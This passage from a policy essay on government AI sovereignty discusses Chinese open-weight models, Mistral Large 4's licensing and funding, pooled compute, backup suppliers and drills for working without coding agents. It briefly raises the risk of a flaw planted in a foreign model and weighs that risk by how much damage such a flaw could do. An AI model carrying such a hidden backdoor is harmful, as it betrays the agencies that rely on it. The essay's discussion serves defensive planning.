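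Relying on Chinese open-weight models also carries political risk. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a newsletter article on deeplearning.ai, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said on 22 July that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Fable 5, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. Sanctions could make it hard to buy support from Moonshot or to sell software built with its model to American customers, though anyone who had already downloaded the model would keep their copy. Chinese companies could also stop releasing their models for download. Epoch already lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through Alibaba's service.

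A sensible compromise is to choose a model according to how much damage a planted flaw could do. Using a Chinese model to write tests for a public website seems a reasonable risk if the machine it runs on has no access to anything else. For power-grid software, a government would do better to use a somewhat weaker model from a country it trusts, if one exists.

### Mistral and the price of a national model

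Mistral Large 4, from Mistral AI in Paris, is the strongest evidence that a country without a leading AI company can still build a capable model. When Mistral previewed it on 6 October 2026, Artificial Analysis called it the most intelligent model from outside the United States and China. Mistral released the weights on 29 October. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that the model has about a trillion parameters, about 52 billion of them active at each step, and that the developer's examples all run on eight graphics processors. Mistral claims only the top score among Western open-weight models and acknowledges that Chinese ones are ahead.

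France therefore has a company that can decide what to train and release, but that company is less independent in its hardware, funding and distribution. IO+'s *Mistral Large 4* (2026) describes training in Mistral's own European data centres, but on 3,800 processors from the American company Nvidia. The South Korean company Samsung led the September funding round, and the weights are hosted on Hugging Face, which Nvidia has agreed to buy. If the US government stopped chip sales to France, Mistral could keep using its existing machines, but it would have serious difficulty building the gigawatt of computing capacity it plans to have by 2030.

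The terms have become stricter as well. Mistral AI's *Mistral 3* announced the previous large model under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone offer it as a service. Organisations can run and adapt Large 4 for themselves, but they need a separate commercial licence to offer it as a service to others. A central government IT office that wanted to host it for twenty ministries might have to buy one. The office would still be in a much better position than a hosted model's customer, because the software would keep running while a licence dispute went to court.

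Few countries could copy France, where Mistral raised €3 billion in September at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Mistral calls this the largest equity round by any European technology company, but Anthropic was worth almost $2 trillion when it went public two months later. Even with this funding, Mistral trails the Chinese open models, so a smaller country that spent heavily on its own general-purpose model would probably end up with one worse than those it could download for free.

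### Specialise and pool

García-Herrero and Dutta (2026), in *Programmable Sovereignty*, describe an "N-2 problem", in which only two of the world's N states, the United States and China, can hope to control everything that AI depends on. They rate seven economies on eleven layers of production, from minerals to models, and on seven ways of governing technology. The economies' strengths barely overlap. The European Union and India are good at governing technology but weak at production, while Taiwan makes the most advanced chips but has little governing power. They conclude that such economies should specialise and pool their resources, above all computing power.

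They claim only that the pool would let members move critical work, keep operating through a cut-off and negotiate their return, which would make dependence reversible but not end it. That is a good standard for judging any of the five options. But they overstate how hard it is to switch, at least for coding agents, because a ministry can change the model behind its harness in weeks even if it could never rebuild the chip industry.

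A pool of computing power would also save less money than it appears to. Shared reserves save money when members need them at different times, but a US order would hit every member at once, so the pool would need nearly enough chips to supply them all simultaneously. Members would save more by sharing other work, such as testing models, maintaining a harness and negotiating licences. The pool would also need a model to run, and for now the options are Mistral's or a Chinese one.

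The European Union has part of what it needs. EuroHPC, its shared supercomputing programme, is one of three precedents that García-Herrero and Dutta examine, though they find that none amounts to the full arrangement they propose. Mistral says that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is testing open and closed models for hacking ability. The European Commission's enforcement powers under the AI Act, in force since August 2026, are stronger, but they only let it keep a model out of Europe, not make a company supply one. They could even reduce supply, because the Act's exemptions for freely licensed models do not cover models that pose "systemic risk", a category that depends partly on the computing power used in training.

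*The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), by economists at Cambridge's Bennett School, argues that middle powers should secure a place in global supply chains and fix their particular weak points instead of racing, because most parts of the AI supply chain have alternatives. It recommends support for open models, tougher competition policy, and public contracts that favour domestic suppliers. It presents Vietnam as a good example for combining a flagship domestic company and research on local-language models with foreign partnerships. It criticises Britain for paying for computing power without committing public bodies to use the results.

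The United Arab Emirates has more money than most such countries but still does not aim to make everything itself. In Khaleej Times' *UAE push for AI sovereignty extends into defence technology* (2026), Hisham Fadel, founder of the Abu Dhabi company defenseAI, defines sovereignty as sufficient control over a country's data, infrastructure, software, upgrades and operational decisions. His company employs more than 100 engineers on battle-management software. Fadel has a commercial interest in this definition because he sells to governments that want sovereignty, but it usefully includes upgrades, which buyers tend to forget. The company and the control tower that logs federal agents give the UAE a good deal of oversight and some control of execution, but not a frontier model.

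### Guarantees and second suppliers

An ally might prefer to keep using American agents and get a promise that it will not be cut off. A contract with OpenAI or Anthropic can provide for notice periods and priority access, but neither company can promise to disobey a US order, so a useful guarantee also has to come from the US government.

The best form of access would probably be a copy of the model's weights held inside the country, like the Pentagon's copy of Claude Gov, which Anthropic cannot monitor or shut down. An ally with such a copy could have kept working through the June suspension. The US government would have to approve the export and would worry about theft, so only close allies are likely to get one, and they would need something to offer in return. Taiwan has its chip factories and the Netherlands makes the machines that go into them, but a government that relies on American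 military protection will hesitate to threaten to cut off either supply. A country without a local copy would have to rely on a US promise of access, which may not bind the next administration.

Keeping several suppliers is cheaper, and any ministry can start immediately. The suppliers should answer to different governments, since the US government can give two American companies the same order on the same day. In the earlier example of an agency that loses its agents for six months, switching within a day to a substitute 70% as productive cut the loss from 3,600 changes to about 1,100. Going by METR's curve, an open agent with a third of the leader's time horizon would be about 70% as productive on day-long tasks. So a hosted open model, tested in advance and kept working through regular use on a small share of routine tasks, is enough to remove most of the harm of a long cut-off. I think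 this is the best value of the five options for most governments.

### Engineers who can work without agents

All of this depends on having people who understand the software. They have to notice when the substitute works less well on the tax system than on the website, repair the harness, and decide which changes can wait. Fadel says that experts who combine defence, AI and operational planning are hard to recruit anywhere, and a ministry that pays civil-service salaries will find it harder than he does.

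A government could measure how much it depends on the agents by switching them off in one department for a week each year and recording how much work the staff finish without them. The drill should include the oldest systems, where the fewest people know the code, and at least one urgent security fix. If the staff can't complete the fix, the department needs to hire or retrain people before it gives the agents more of its work. The department should also run the drill with the open-weight substitute, because a fallback that nobody has used under pressure may take far longer than a day to start.
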